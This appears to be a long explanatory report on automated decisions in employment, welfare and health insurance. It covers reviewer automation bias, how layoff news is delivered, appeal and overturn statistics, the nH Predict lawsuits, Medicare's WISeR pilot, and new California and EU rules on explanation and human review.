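In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated recommendations that favoured some racial groups over others. The candidates were all men and equally qualified, and participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). With a biased system, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90 percent of the time (*BiasLab*, 2026). The committee that approved the dispatcher's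 layoff could have deferred to the AI just as readily, although nobody on it wished to penalize sick leave.

Reviewers who intervene can make decisions less accurate. In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*), 292 people chose whether to base a prediction on a recommendation from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and final accuracy fell.

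The research on judges is less one-sided. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports that in one laboratory study algorithmic advice led people to change their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. In a trial of a risk tool, judges followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, while other studies found frequent overrides. Some judges did better than the algorithm. In another laboratory study, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. So reviewers don't always accept an algorithm's recommendations, but they are not reliably good at choosing which ones to reject.

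### What a reviewer needs

A law that requires a human reviewer, as a California rule does, achieves little if the reviewer has only four minutes and a score to work from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a matter of organizational design. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, train on cases in which it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding it should not damage their careers, as it will if managers judge them by how many files they close.

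Reviewers also need evidence from outside the system. If the caseworker sees only the wage record that the software used, he will reach the same conclusion as the software. If he also has the doctor's letter, he can notice that a man with a spinal injury is supposedly working at Harlow Foods, and ring the company to check. Even then, he can find only mistakes that leave some trace, and the file had no record that the claimant was in hospital on the day of the deadline.

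*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on oversight, which concentrates on whether the official uses the software well rather than whether the person subject to the decision has a chance to understand and question it. For the agency, this would mean contacting the claimant before refusing the claim, as well as giving the caseworker a better interface.

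An organization can test its reviewers by recording how often they reject the software's recommendations. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses this rate to judge whether oversight in state and county welfare systems is more than nominal. The rate has to be compared with an estimate of how often the software is wrong. If software refuses 1,000 claims in a month, and appeals and spot checks suggest that about 50 refusals are wrong, reviewers who overturn 10 have caught at most about a fifth of the errors. If only 12 refusals were wrong, the same 10 overrides could mean that reviewers caught most of them. The organization could also add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

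Careful checking takes time, so it makes sense to focus it on refusals. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and its software would grant 7,000. At 20 minutes per file, checking every claim would take 3,333 hours, but checking only the 3,000 proposed refusals would take 1,000. Claimants with valid claims would get their money sooner, and a person would still consider everyone who stood to lose. The software would grant some claims by mistake, which is tolerable if the agency bears the cost but much worse if it demands the money back five years later.

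### Who delivers the news

The third role is telling the person the decision once it is final. *Just a Little Respect*, by Richter, König and colleagues, reports two experiments in Germany on what the messenger does, with 344 participants in total. All of them imagined working in sales at a struggling telecommunications company and being called in to see the boss.

The first experiment had 104 participants, mostly students. The boss either gave a vague reason or cited the department's inefficiency and the selection criteria (age, length of service and having no family to support). When Alex reacted with shock, the boss either said nothing or apologized, praised Alex's reliability and promised a good reference. The second experiment had 240 participants, more than half of them employees. Either the boss or an outside consultant delivered the news, and either stayed silent or spoke respectfully.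 The table shows averages on five-point scales.

| Change in the meeting | Fairness of the procedure | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Silence → respectful words (first experiment) | 3.26 → 3.69 | 3.44 → 2.96 |
| Vague reason → specific reason (first experiment) | 3.33 → 3.63 | 3.28 → 3.11 (not significant) |
| Silence → respectful words (second experiment) | 2.95 → 3.45 | 3.71 → 3.46 |
| Consultant → supervisor (second experiment) | 2.86 → 3.57 | 3.98 → 3.15 |

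Specific reasons made the meeting seem fairer but did not detectably reduce anger or the wish to complain. Respectful treatment reduced anger in both experiments and the wish to complain in the first. The messenger's identity had the largest effect, with a standardized difference in anger of about 1.1 between the consultant and the supervisor. None of the changes significantly affected willingness to sue, which was low throughout.

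Participants rated the way the consultant treated them almost as highly as the way the supervisor did (4.05 and 4.20). But the consultant's respectful words, which included passing on the supervisor's praise, did not significantly improve how fair the procedure seemed, while the same words from the supervisor did. People apparently resented the supervisor's absence. They also felt much more strongly that the supervisor had failed in his obligations when the consultant took over, although that is close to restating what happened in the story.

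The layoffs were imagined, but 22 percent of the people in the second experiment had been laid off before, and students and employees gave similar answers. Richter and colleagues also summarize earlier scenario research in which having a third party in the room made people feel less respected, and a security guard or a public walk to the exit made them angrier.

### Teaching managers to do it

Managers can learn to hold these meetings better. *Displaying Fairness While Delivering Bad News*, by Richter, König and colleagues, tested a course that taught a six-step procedure: prepare the setting, give the news at once, explain the reasons, respond to the employee's emotions, discuss what happens next, and summarize. The course also taught Leventhal's rules and let trainees rehearse. In the first trial, 51 people, mostly students, either took a half-day workshop or had no training, then role-played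 a layoff with an actor who asked questions such as "Why me?". An observer who did not know which participants had been trained rated the trained group as fairer on all the rules the researchers measured.

In the second trial, 25 students spent about three hours on an online version of the course, 25 spent half an hour reading about the six steps, and 25 did nothing. The two women who played the laid-off employee then rated their anger and their willingness to sue on five-point scales.

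| Messenger's preparation | Anger | Willingness to sue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.32 | 3.19 |
| Half an hour on the six steps | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| About three hours, with fairness rules and rehearsal | 2.52 | 2.32 |

A checklist alone did not make the employee less angry. Richter and colleagues credit the fairness lessons, but the full course also included rehearsal and videos and took six times as long, so any of these could explain the difference. The ratings also came from two people who played a part repeatedly, and neither had lost a job.

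Training did not make the task easier for the messenger. In the second trial, trained students felt less negative before the meeting, but afterwards they were as distressed as everyone else and no more confident.

### Why managers avoid the meeting

Managers who dread layoff meetings may keep them short. Folger and Skarlicki (1998), in *When Tough Times Make Tough Bosses*, used a scenario study and a field survey to investigate why managers often lay people off abruptly. Managers' discomfort and the time they set aside for each meeting depended on whether mismanagement or outside conditions had caused the layoffs. Managers also expected more trouble, such as hostile confrontations, when the company was to blame. Employees laid off because of mismanagement may therefore get less time to ask for an explanation, even though they have more reason to demand one.

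Fair treatment depends on money and organization as well as courage. Gilliland and Schepers, in *Why we do the things we do*, surveyed 543 human resources managers to find out what predicts how much notice and information laid-off people receive. In their model, costs and practical constraints can limit fair treatment even when managers want to provide it. For example, a supervisor may have one meeting room and twelve people to see before lunch.

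### The argument for an AI messenger

Liu's *Do Androids Dream of Bad News?* sets out the case for having software deliver bad news, which could spare both sides discomfort. People who hate giving bad news tend to withhold or soften it, and Liu cites research in which they delivered it more honestly and accurately by computer than by telephone or face to face. Software doesn't fear an angry reply, and recipients might prefer to get the news in private, without having to stay composed in front of the boss. They may also resent a bad result less when they see no human motive behind it, like the customers Garvey and colleagues studied.

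Liu also gives several objections. People can take the use of a machine as a sign that they aren't worth a human messenger's time, and Liu considers it completely inappropriate for news of a death in the family. An organization that automates hard conversations may lose the ability to hold them. People may blame the software more if it seems to act on its own, and in one experiment participants especially disliked a robot instructor that gave them negative feedback. A person could take over when someone becomes very upset, but the handover would expose the deception if the software had been posing as human.

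If people in Richter's experiments objected to a polite consultant because their supervisor stayed away, people may object to a polite chatbot for the same reason. The experiments did not include a chatbot, though, and a worker who has a bad relationship with her supervisor might welcome one. Asking people in advance which messenger they would prefer, as Liu suggests, would help. An employer could ask all staff long before it planned any layoffs, since asking only the people on the list would reveal the decision.

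Sparing managers discomfort isn't always a benefit either. A manager who has to tell the dispatcher in person has a reason to find out beforehand why the software ranked her so low, and might discover the medical leave. The manager loses that reason if a chatbot delivers the news.

Software could still do much of the preparation. It could gather the facts, draft a letter for the manager to check, and play the shocked employee when the manager rehearses the meeting. Afterward, it could answer the employee's questions about severance at any hour.

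### What 400 meetings cost

Suppose the dispatcher's company lays off 400 of its 4,000 staff. Individual 30-minute meetings would take 200 hours, or ten hours for each of 20 managers. Thirteen 30-minute group calls, with up to 31 people on each, would take six and a half hours and save the company about 193 hours.

If a manager's time costs $100 an hour, the 200 hours come to $20,000, or $50 per person laid off. A half-day course for the 20 managers would add 80 hours, or $8,000. If each job cost the company $60,000 a year, the layoffs would save it $24 million a year, and the meetings and training would cost about 0.1 percent of the first year's saving. Cost is therefore a weak argument for a group call or a chatbot at this scale. Scheduling is a better argument, because news of the first meetings will reach everybody else within the hour. The company could reduce that problem by having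 more managers hold meetings at the same time.

If a benefits agency refuses 3,000 claims a month, giving each claimant a half-hour meeting would take 1,500 hours a month. Claimants also have no supervisor whose absence would hurt them. A clear letter and a phone number that reaches a person with their file may serve them better than an appointment in an office across town.

### What a meeting can't repair

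If the company skipped the meetings and split the money, each person would get $50, which would hardly make up for hearing the decision on a group call. But a meeting doesn't replace lost wages, and a manager who hears about the dispatcher's medical leave can help her only by telling someone who can correct the ranking.

Kind words can also be false. Alex's boss assured him that the decision had nothing to do with his skills, which was true because the company had based it on age, length of service and family circumstances. The dispatcher's company ranked its staff largely on performance, so a manager who gave her the same assurance would be lying, and she could find that out from her file.

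## Do appeals correct wrong denials?

The benefit claimant and the dispatcher both challenged their decisions in time, which most people in their position don't do. Those who do appeal often win. A high success rate doesn't prove that the system catches its mistakes or that most denials are mistakes.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people. They require prior authorization for some kinds of care, meaning the insurer must approve the care in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that these insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent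 of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

Appeals are much rarer in the plans that Americans buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied in-network claims for care that patients had already received, and at least 262,982 appeals, a rate of 0.3 percent. Insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials that people appealed. Administrative problems, such as a duplicate or late claim, made up 25 percent of the reasons insurers recorded for denials, and lack of medical necessity made up only 5 percent.

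Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a long-term disability. Someone who disputes a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look at it again, a step called mandatory reconsideration, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks 3.6 million initial decisions made from 2021 to 2025. Claimants asked for reconsideration of 20 percent of these decisions and appealed 7 percent.

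| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Marketplace plans, 2024 | PIP, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could appeal | 4.1 million refused requests | 85 million denied claims | 3.6 million decisions, 46% of them refusals |
| Share appealed | 11.5% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Share of appeals won | 80.7% | 34% | 65% of those that reached a hearing |
| Decisions reversed on appeal, as a share of the first row | 9.3% | 0.1% | 3% at a hearing, about 1% before one |

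The PIP percentages look low partly because they include people who got an award and were content with it. Even if everyone who won at a hearing had initially been refused outright, tribunals would have reversed only about 7 percent of refusals.

Newer American figures, for 2025, cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that these insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43 percent in marketplace plans. The fall from 80.7 to 67 percent in Medicare Advantage may reflect only which insurers and requests KFF counted.

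### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

People who know the agency denied them based on someone else's wages are more likely to appeal than people who earn too much to qualify. Those who appeal are therefore not a random sample of the people denied, and their success rate can't be applied to those who didn't appeal.

In Medicare Advantage, insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals in 2024 and upheld about 91,000, while some 3.6 million went unchallenged. If every reversal corrected a mistake, these figures are compatible with any error rate from 9 percent, if all the unchallenged refusals were right, to 98 percent, if all of those were wrong.

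Even the 9 percent may be too high. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor later supplied a required document that was missing from the first request. In such cases the patient waited unnecessarily, but the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable given the documents it had.

In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, the overturn rate can depend heavily on who appeals. In 2022, people appealed only 1.5 percent of refusals for medical equipment and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. They appealed 19.6 percent of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent. Perhaps only people with very strong cases thought equipment was worth an appeal, so the higher overturn rate isn't good evidence that officials were worse at judging equipment claims. Rarer appeals don't always succeed more often, however. People appealed only 6.6 percent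 of refusals for hospital outpatient services, and most of those appeals also failed.

The outcome of an appeal also depends on the reviewer's attitude. Among the big Medicare Advantage insurers in 2025, Centene reversed more than 90 percent of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 percent. A high rate can result from careless initial denials or from generous reconsideration, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

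### Ten thousand denials

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 denials and 1,500 of them are wrong. If 10 percent of the wrongly denied people (150) appeal and 80 percent of those win, the appeals correct 120 mistakes and leave 1,380 in place.

| | Wrong denials | Wrongly denied people who appeal | Corrected | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,500 | 150 | 120 | 1,380 |
| Twice as many appeal | 1,500 | 300 | 240 | 1,260 |
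| Half as many initial errors | 750 | 75 | 60 | 690 |

Doubling the appeal rate helps 120 more people, while halving the errors cuts the number still wrongly denied after appeals from 1,380 to 690, even though the number of successful appeals also halves. To reach 690 through appeals alone, 67.5 percent of wrongly denied people would have to appeal. Better reviewers would hardly help, because even if all 150 appellants won, 1,350 wrong denials would still stand.

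The agency's published overturn rate depends on how many rightly denied people appeal, which the table doesn't show. If 50 do and all lose, the agency reports 120 successful appeals out of 200, or 60 percent. If 450 do and all lose, it reports 120 out of 600, or 20 percent. The agency looks more careless in the first case, although it made the same mistakes in both.

Appeals are still worthwhile, partly because they reveal errors that the agency can look for in other files. If 30 of the 120 successful appellants had a stranger's wages on file, the agency could search all 10,000 files for wage records matched by name alone and correct the errors for people who never appealed. An agency that corrects only the 30 files wastes most of what it learned, as Robodebt's managers did with their tribunal defeats.

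Another way to reduce errors is to make fewer decisions. Healthcare Dive reports that major American insurers say they had cut prior authorizations by 11 percent by April 2026. Whether that prevents many wrong denials depends on which requirements they dropped. Ending a check that nearly everybody passed would save paperwork but prevent few denials.

### The people who don't appeal

Many people don't know they can appeal a denial. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40 percent of insured adults thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51 percent were unsure and 9 percent thought they had no such right. Thirty-four percent of people with marketplace plans knew of the right, compared with 58 percent of people on Medicare. About one in ten adults who had an insurance problem in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

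Even for people who know they can appeal, doing so takes time and strength that the denial may have used up. In Britain, a typical new PIP claim took 18 weeks to decide in April 2026, and a typical reconsideration took another 43 days. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), a British government release, gives an average of 37 weeks for benefit cases that tribunals resolved from April to June. The three stages add up to about 14 months, not counting the time a claimant needs to gather evidence between them. A claimant living on savings may have to take whatever else is available, and one with severe depression may not open the denial letter.

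Extra stages also reduce the number of appeals. The Institute for Fiscal Studies report *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* explains that mandatory reconsideration, introduced in 2013, filters out cases before they reach a tribunal, and that delays can discourage people from appealing. DWP changed 16 percent of the initial decisions it reconsidered, while tribunals changed 65 percent of those that reached a hearing. Some of that gap must come from weaker cases dropping out before the hearing. Some people with good cases probably drop out too, since two refusals from the same department give them little reason to expect a tribunal to decide differently.

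Deadlines also prevent people from appealing. In Michigan, some people learned that MiDAS had accused them of fraud only after the time to appeal had run out. The claimant who spent the appeal period in hospital had no real chance to appeal, but he would appear in a table of appeal rates as someone who did not object.

People who don't appeal a denial haven't always given up something they were owed. Some accept the reason for the denial, and American doctors can often submit a new claim instead of appealing. KFF notes that an insurer may then pay the new claim while the original still counts as a denial in the statistics. The share of people in each group is unknown, and appeals can't show how many unchallenged denials are wrong, so an agency should check a random sample of them. If trained staff reopen 500 and find 60 mistakes, the error rate among unchallenged denials is probably about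 12 percent, give or take 3 points.

### What people want from a review

Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between ways of reviewing a decision that an algorithm had made about them. The options differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included dignity and having somebody fully understand their situation, but also that such a review seemed most likely to end in their favour.

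Later work is consistent with this. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued human re-review however often the system made mistakes, and the landlords Yurrita interviewed wanted to know who was responsible. None of these studies followed people through a real appeal, so it is unclear from them how long people would wait for a hearing. British benefit tribunals let people speak to a human panel, but they are slower than a chatbot that reconsidered claims overnight without one.

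Independent review seems to make decisions more accurate as well as making the process look fairer. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, whereas patients in Medicaid and marketplace plans have to ask for outside review where it is available. KFF cites a suggestion by the US health department's inspector general that automatic review gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to take the first appeal seriously, which may help explain why they reverse more of their refusals than insurers in the other two markets. The three markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it may mean that outside review also improves decisions in cases that never reach the outside reviewer.

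### The nH Predict lawsuits

The best-known dispute over AI in coverage decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a fractured leg and ankle, got about 19 days of rehabilitation before UnitedHealth stopped paying. His family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. His estate leads a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

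Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also traces the widely repeated claim that the tool has a "90% error rate" to the complaint, which alleges that appeals reversed about 90 percent of the denials patients challenged and that about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 18 reversals are good evidence that the insurer sometimes refused care it should have covered, but almost no evidence about the 9,980 denials that nobody appealed. The low appeal rate matters more than the reversal rate, because an insurer that knew how few people appealed could save money on wrong denials even if it lost nearly every appeal. According to JD Supra, the complaint in a similar case against Humana alleges that Humana did this.

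A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). But Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, the tool could have determined most outcomes even though a person signed each one.

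The Minnesota judge dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Under the plan documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" were to make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suggestive, but UnitedHealth adopted the contractor and the tool together, so the increase doesn't establish the tool's own effect.

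Neither court has decided whether software made the denials. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the Minnesota plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class certification and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In the Humana case, a judge let the claims proceed in August 2025 (MLex, *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI*, 2025). The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) set an October 15, 2026 deadline for requesting class certification there, with written arguments continuing until April 2027.

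Unlike individual appeals, a class action could compensate people who never appealed. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the Minnesota plaintiffs propose to measure part of the loss by how much members overpaid for their plans, so a member might recover some money without proving that a particular denial was wrong. But Gene Lokken died long before this proposal, and a payment in 2028 would come too late to provide the rehabilitation a patient needed in 2022.

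### Medicare's AI pilot

On January 1, 2026, the US government began testing whether technologies such as AI can review requests for treatment in traditional Medicare, which had required prior authorization for very few services. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington need approval for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse. These include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve stimulator implants and some procedures for joint and back pain.

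Neither savings nor appeal rates can show whether WISeR's refusals are correct. The pilot may well save money, since an earlier prior authorization scheme for non-emergency ambulances saved Medicare about $650 million over four years. But refusing a useful implant saves money just as refusing a useless one does. In 2022, the last year for which KFF found comparable figures, people appealed 6.4 percent of refusals in traditional Medicare and got 1.8 percent of refusals reversed. Similar figures for WISeR could mean that its decisions were excellent, or that they were bad and hardly anybody contested them. A much better test would be for doctors to review a random sample of WISeR's refusals without knowing the AI's answer.

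### AI on both sides of an appeal

A language model can read a denial letter, identify the condition the person supposedly failed, list the documents needed to respond and draft the appeal. This reduces the effort that stops many people from appealing. KFF says AI tools may help patients and doctors with appeals and may reduce the administrative errors that cause improper denials, but its appeal counts don't separate letters that software drafted from the rest.

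British tribunals received 46,000 benefit appeals from April to June 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. Chatbots may have contributed, but appeals would have risen even without them. DWP completed 42 percent more reconsiderations in the three months to April than a year before, so many more people became able to appeal, and the share of new PIP claims that it granted fell from 43 to 37 percent.

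If AI made appealing easy, half of the 1,500 people wrongly denied in the example of 10,000 denials might appeal, and so might 2,550 of the 8,500 rightly denied. The agency would receive 3,300 appeals instead of 200. If hurried reviewers reversed only half of the wrong denials they saw, instead of 80 percent, they would still correct 375 mistakes, about three times as many as before. But people would wait much longer. In one quarter, British tribunals received 46,000 benefit cases and resolved 31,000, and they had 129,000 open at the end of June. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about a year even with no new appeals.

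So agencies will be tempted to have AI screen appeals as well. The safest way to use it is to find the strong appeals. DWP already reverses some PIP decisions after the claimant appeals but before the hearing. It did this in 37 percent of appeals against initial decisions made in 2020–21, but only 17 percent for those made in 2024–25. Tribunals overturn about two thirds of the decisions that reach a hearing, so the department is probably still making many claimants wait 37 weeks for a result it could have predicted. Software could flag those files for an officer, who could pay the claimant that week.

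Using the same software to reject weak appeals is riskier. A tool trained on past results learns only from the small minority who appealed, and may give low scores to people whose letters don't resemble theirs. It could also favor polished writing, which no longer indicates a good case if chatbots write most appeals. A clumsy handwritten letter may contain the only fact that matters. To test a screener, an agency could have officers decide a random share of the appeals it scored as hopeless, without seeing the score, and count how many succeed.

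### Appealing to an employer

In the dispatcher's review, unlike the claimant's appeal, her employer judges its own decision, and no independent reviewer checks it afterward. The review can still correct a plain mistake. The HR officer can exclude the nine weeks of medical leave, see how the dispatcher's ranking changes, and restore her job if the officer has the power to. A worker dismissed for misconduct can produce a witness or show that he was off shift that day. An appeal can also correct the reason for dismissal on a worker's record, which may matter to the next employer even if the worker doesn't get the job back.

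A layoff is harder to undo because employees are ranked against each other. If the company still wants to cut 400 jobs and takes her name off the list, the next person goes on it. That colleague may have had no chance to object, and can fairly complain if the company changes the rule for only one person. The company should instead remove medical leave from everybody's score and run the ranking again, which is easy before anyone leaves and very difficult afterwards. It should therefore show people their records and hear objections while the list is still a draft.

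An internal review won't do much to satisfy a laid-off employee who thinks the company didn't need to cut jobs at all, or that it values the wrong things. An HR officer can check whether the company applied its criteria correctly but usually can't change them. The officer also works for the managers who approved the layoff list.

Outside review is slow. British employment tribunals received 14,000 individual claims from April to June 2026 and resolved 6,100. They had about 70,000 open, which would take almost three years to resolve at that pace. An employer that expects a challenge to take that long has less to fear from a bad decision, and a worker who needs wages now has a strong reason to settle for less than she is owed, or to look for another job and drop the claim.

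## What does the law now require?

The dispatcher's employer gave her ten days to ask for a review, but in most of the United States it didn't have to. Private employers there can usually dismiss people without giving a reason or hearing their side, as long as the real reason isn't an illegal one, such as race or disability. The benefit claimant is in a stronger position because he is dealing with a public agency, and the US Constitution bars the government from taking property without due process. In the European Union, one data protection law covers both kinds of decision when software alone makes them.

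### Being told that software was involved

California's SB 947 will give some workers a right to this information. It applies from 1 July 2027 to public and private employers of any size. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on AI at work. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that two of the others restrict surveillance in workplace bathrooms and AI that infers workers' emotions.

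Under the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that "primarily relied" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone must send a separate notice in plain language when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose this reliance, confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and name a person the employee can contact. It must also explain that the employee can ask about the data the system used and that the employer may not retaliate.

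The text does not define "primarily". An employer that gives a software score 45 percent of the weight may decide that it owes nobody a notice, and an employee who gets no notice may never suspect that software played a part. The law partly compensates for this. If the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it met its duties.

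It is also unclear whether SB 947 would help the dispatcher, because it covers "termination" without defining the word. A court could well include layoffs, since they end jobs just as dismissals do. But employers could argue for a narrower reading, because California's layoff-notice law treats "layoff" as a separate term and uses "termination" for closing a site. They could also dispute whether a simple ranking counts as an automated decision system, since the definition covers scores produced by data analytics but excludes calculators and databases. A broad reading of the "calculator" exception would leave out harmful software like Robodebt's, which used division and subtraction.

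SB 951, which Newsom signed on the same day, concerns jobs that automation replaces, whether a person or a system chooses whom to lay off. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) gives the enacted text. California already required 60 days' notice when a site with at least 75 staff lays off 50 or more of them within 30 days. If automation wholly or substantially caused the layoff, the notice must now begin "This notice is for a technology displacement". It must also give the number, occupations and locations of the jobs, the tasks that software will take over, and the type of system responsible.

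SB 951 sets no start date of its own, so by California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Giella gives July 2027, which is the start date for SB 947. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) confirms that the thresholds and penalties stay the same. A company that cuts 400 jobs across a dozen depots may therefore owe no notice if no depot closes and each loses fewer than 50 people.

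New York went a year without a layoff notice citing AI, which is a reason to expect little from disclosure alone. Employers may think of AI as one cause among several and leave the form's AI box blank. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. California asks employers for specifics, so its form is harder to treat as a formality, but employers still judge whether automation was a "substantial" cause.

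Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring or other employment decisions, according to Giella. Layoff notices must also address whether AI or other technology contributed to the cuts. In New York, legislators were still urging the governor in August to sign a bill requiring private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Bills in Congress would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor.

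These layoff-notice rules all serve governments and economists better than they serve the dispatcher. She might learn from her notice that the company cut her job because a routing program now does the work, but she would not learn why it kept her colleague.

### Reasons and records

An employee covered by SB 947 can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data in the system. The June 2026 draft would have let her ask for more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft, *SB 947* (2026), lists a copy of the last 12 months of data, the system's output, the vendor's name and any completed impact assessment.

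How specific the description is could determine whether someone finds a mistake. A dispatcher who is told that the system used "attendance records over two years" learns only what kind of data it used. If the company tells her that the system counted 45 days of absence between March and May, she will recognize her medical leave. Both are descriptions, and the Labor Commissioner or a court will have to decide whether the vaguer one is "meaningful".

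New York gives workers another way to get the same information. Employers there have had to meet new rules on access to personnel files since 8 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026). Littler's *New York Enacts Broad Employee Access Rights to Personnel Records* (2026) describes a right for current and former employees to see covered records and challenge their contents. The right applies whether or not the employer used software, so there is no need to argue over the meaning of "primarily". However, correcting a record does not in itself reopen a layoff that relied on it.

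The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "meaningful information" about certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case against the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data the assessor used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Binns and colleagues tested this counterfactual form of explanation.

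Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company can't refuse on that ground alone. It has to give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, including those that help decide who loses a job or qualifies for a public benefit, and applies even when a person makes the final decision. Article 86 was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but during 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 relies on those rules to identify high-risk systems, so it will probably be hard to use before then.

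### A human decision

Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the output. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the human can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The law is weakest on what counts as corroboration. The June draft required an "independent investigation", but the enacted text lets the reviewer use "data that was collected or used to produce" the output, or other evidence such as personnel files, work samples and witness interviews. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, describes a reviewer who goes through evaluations, files and interviews, but the text does not require that much. An HR officer could compare the dispatcher's score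 with the attendance record that produced it, find that they match, and truthfully report that the output was corroborated. Human reviewers often miss software's mistakes, so a check against the same data is a poor safeguard against the error she suffered.

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

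Organizations tried to avoid Article 22 by pointing to a human somewhere in the process. SCHUFA, the main German credit agency, argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender that refused a woman a loan made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling could also affect a software vendor that sells staff rankings and an employer that follows them closely.

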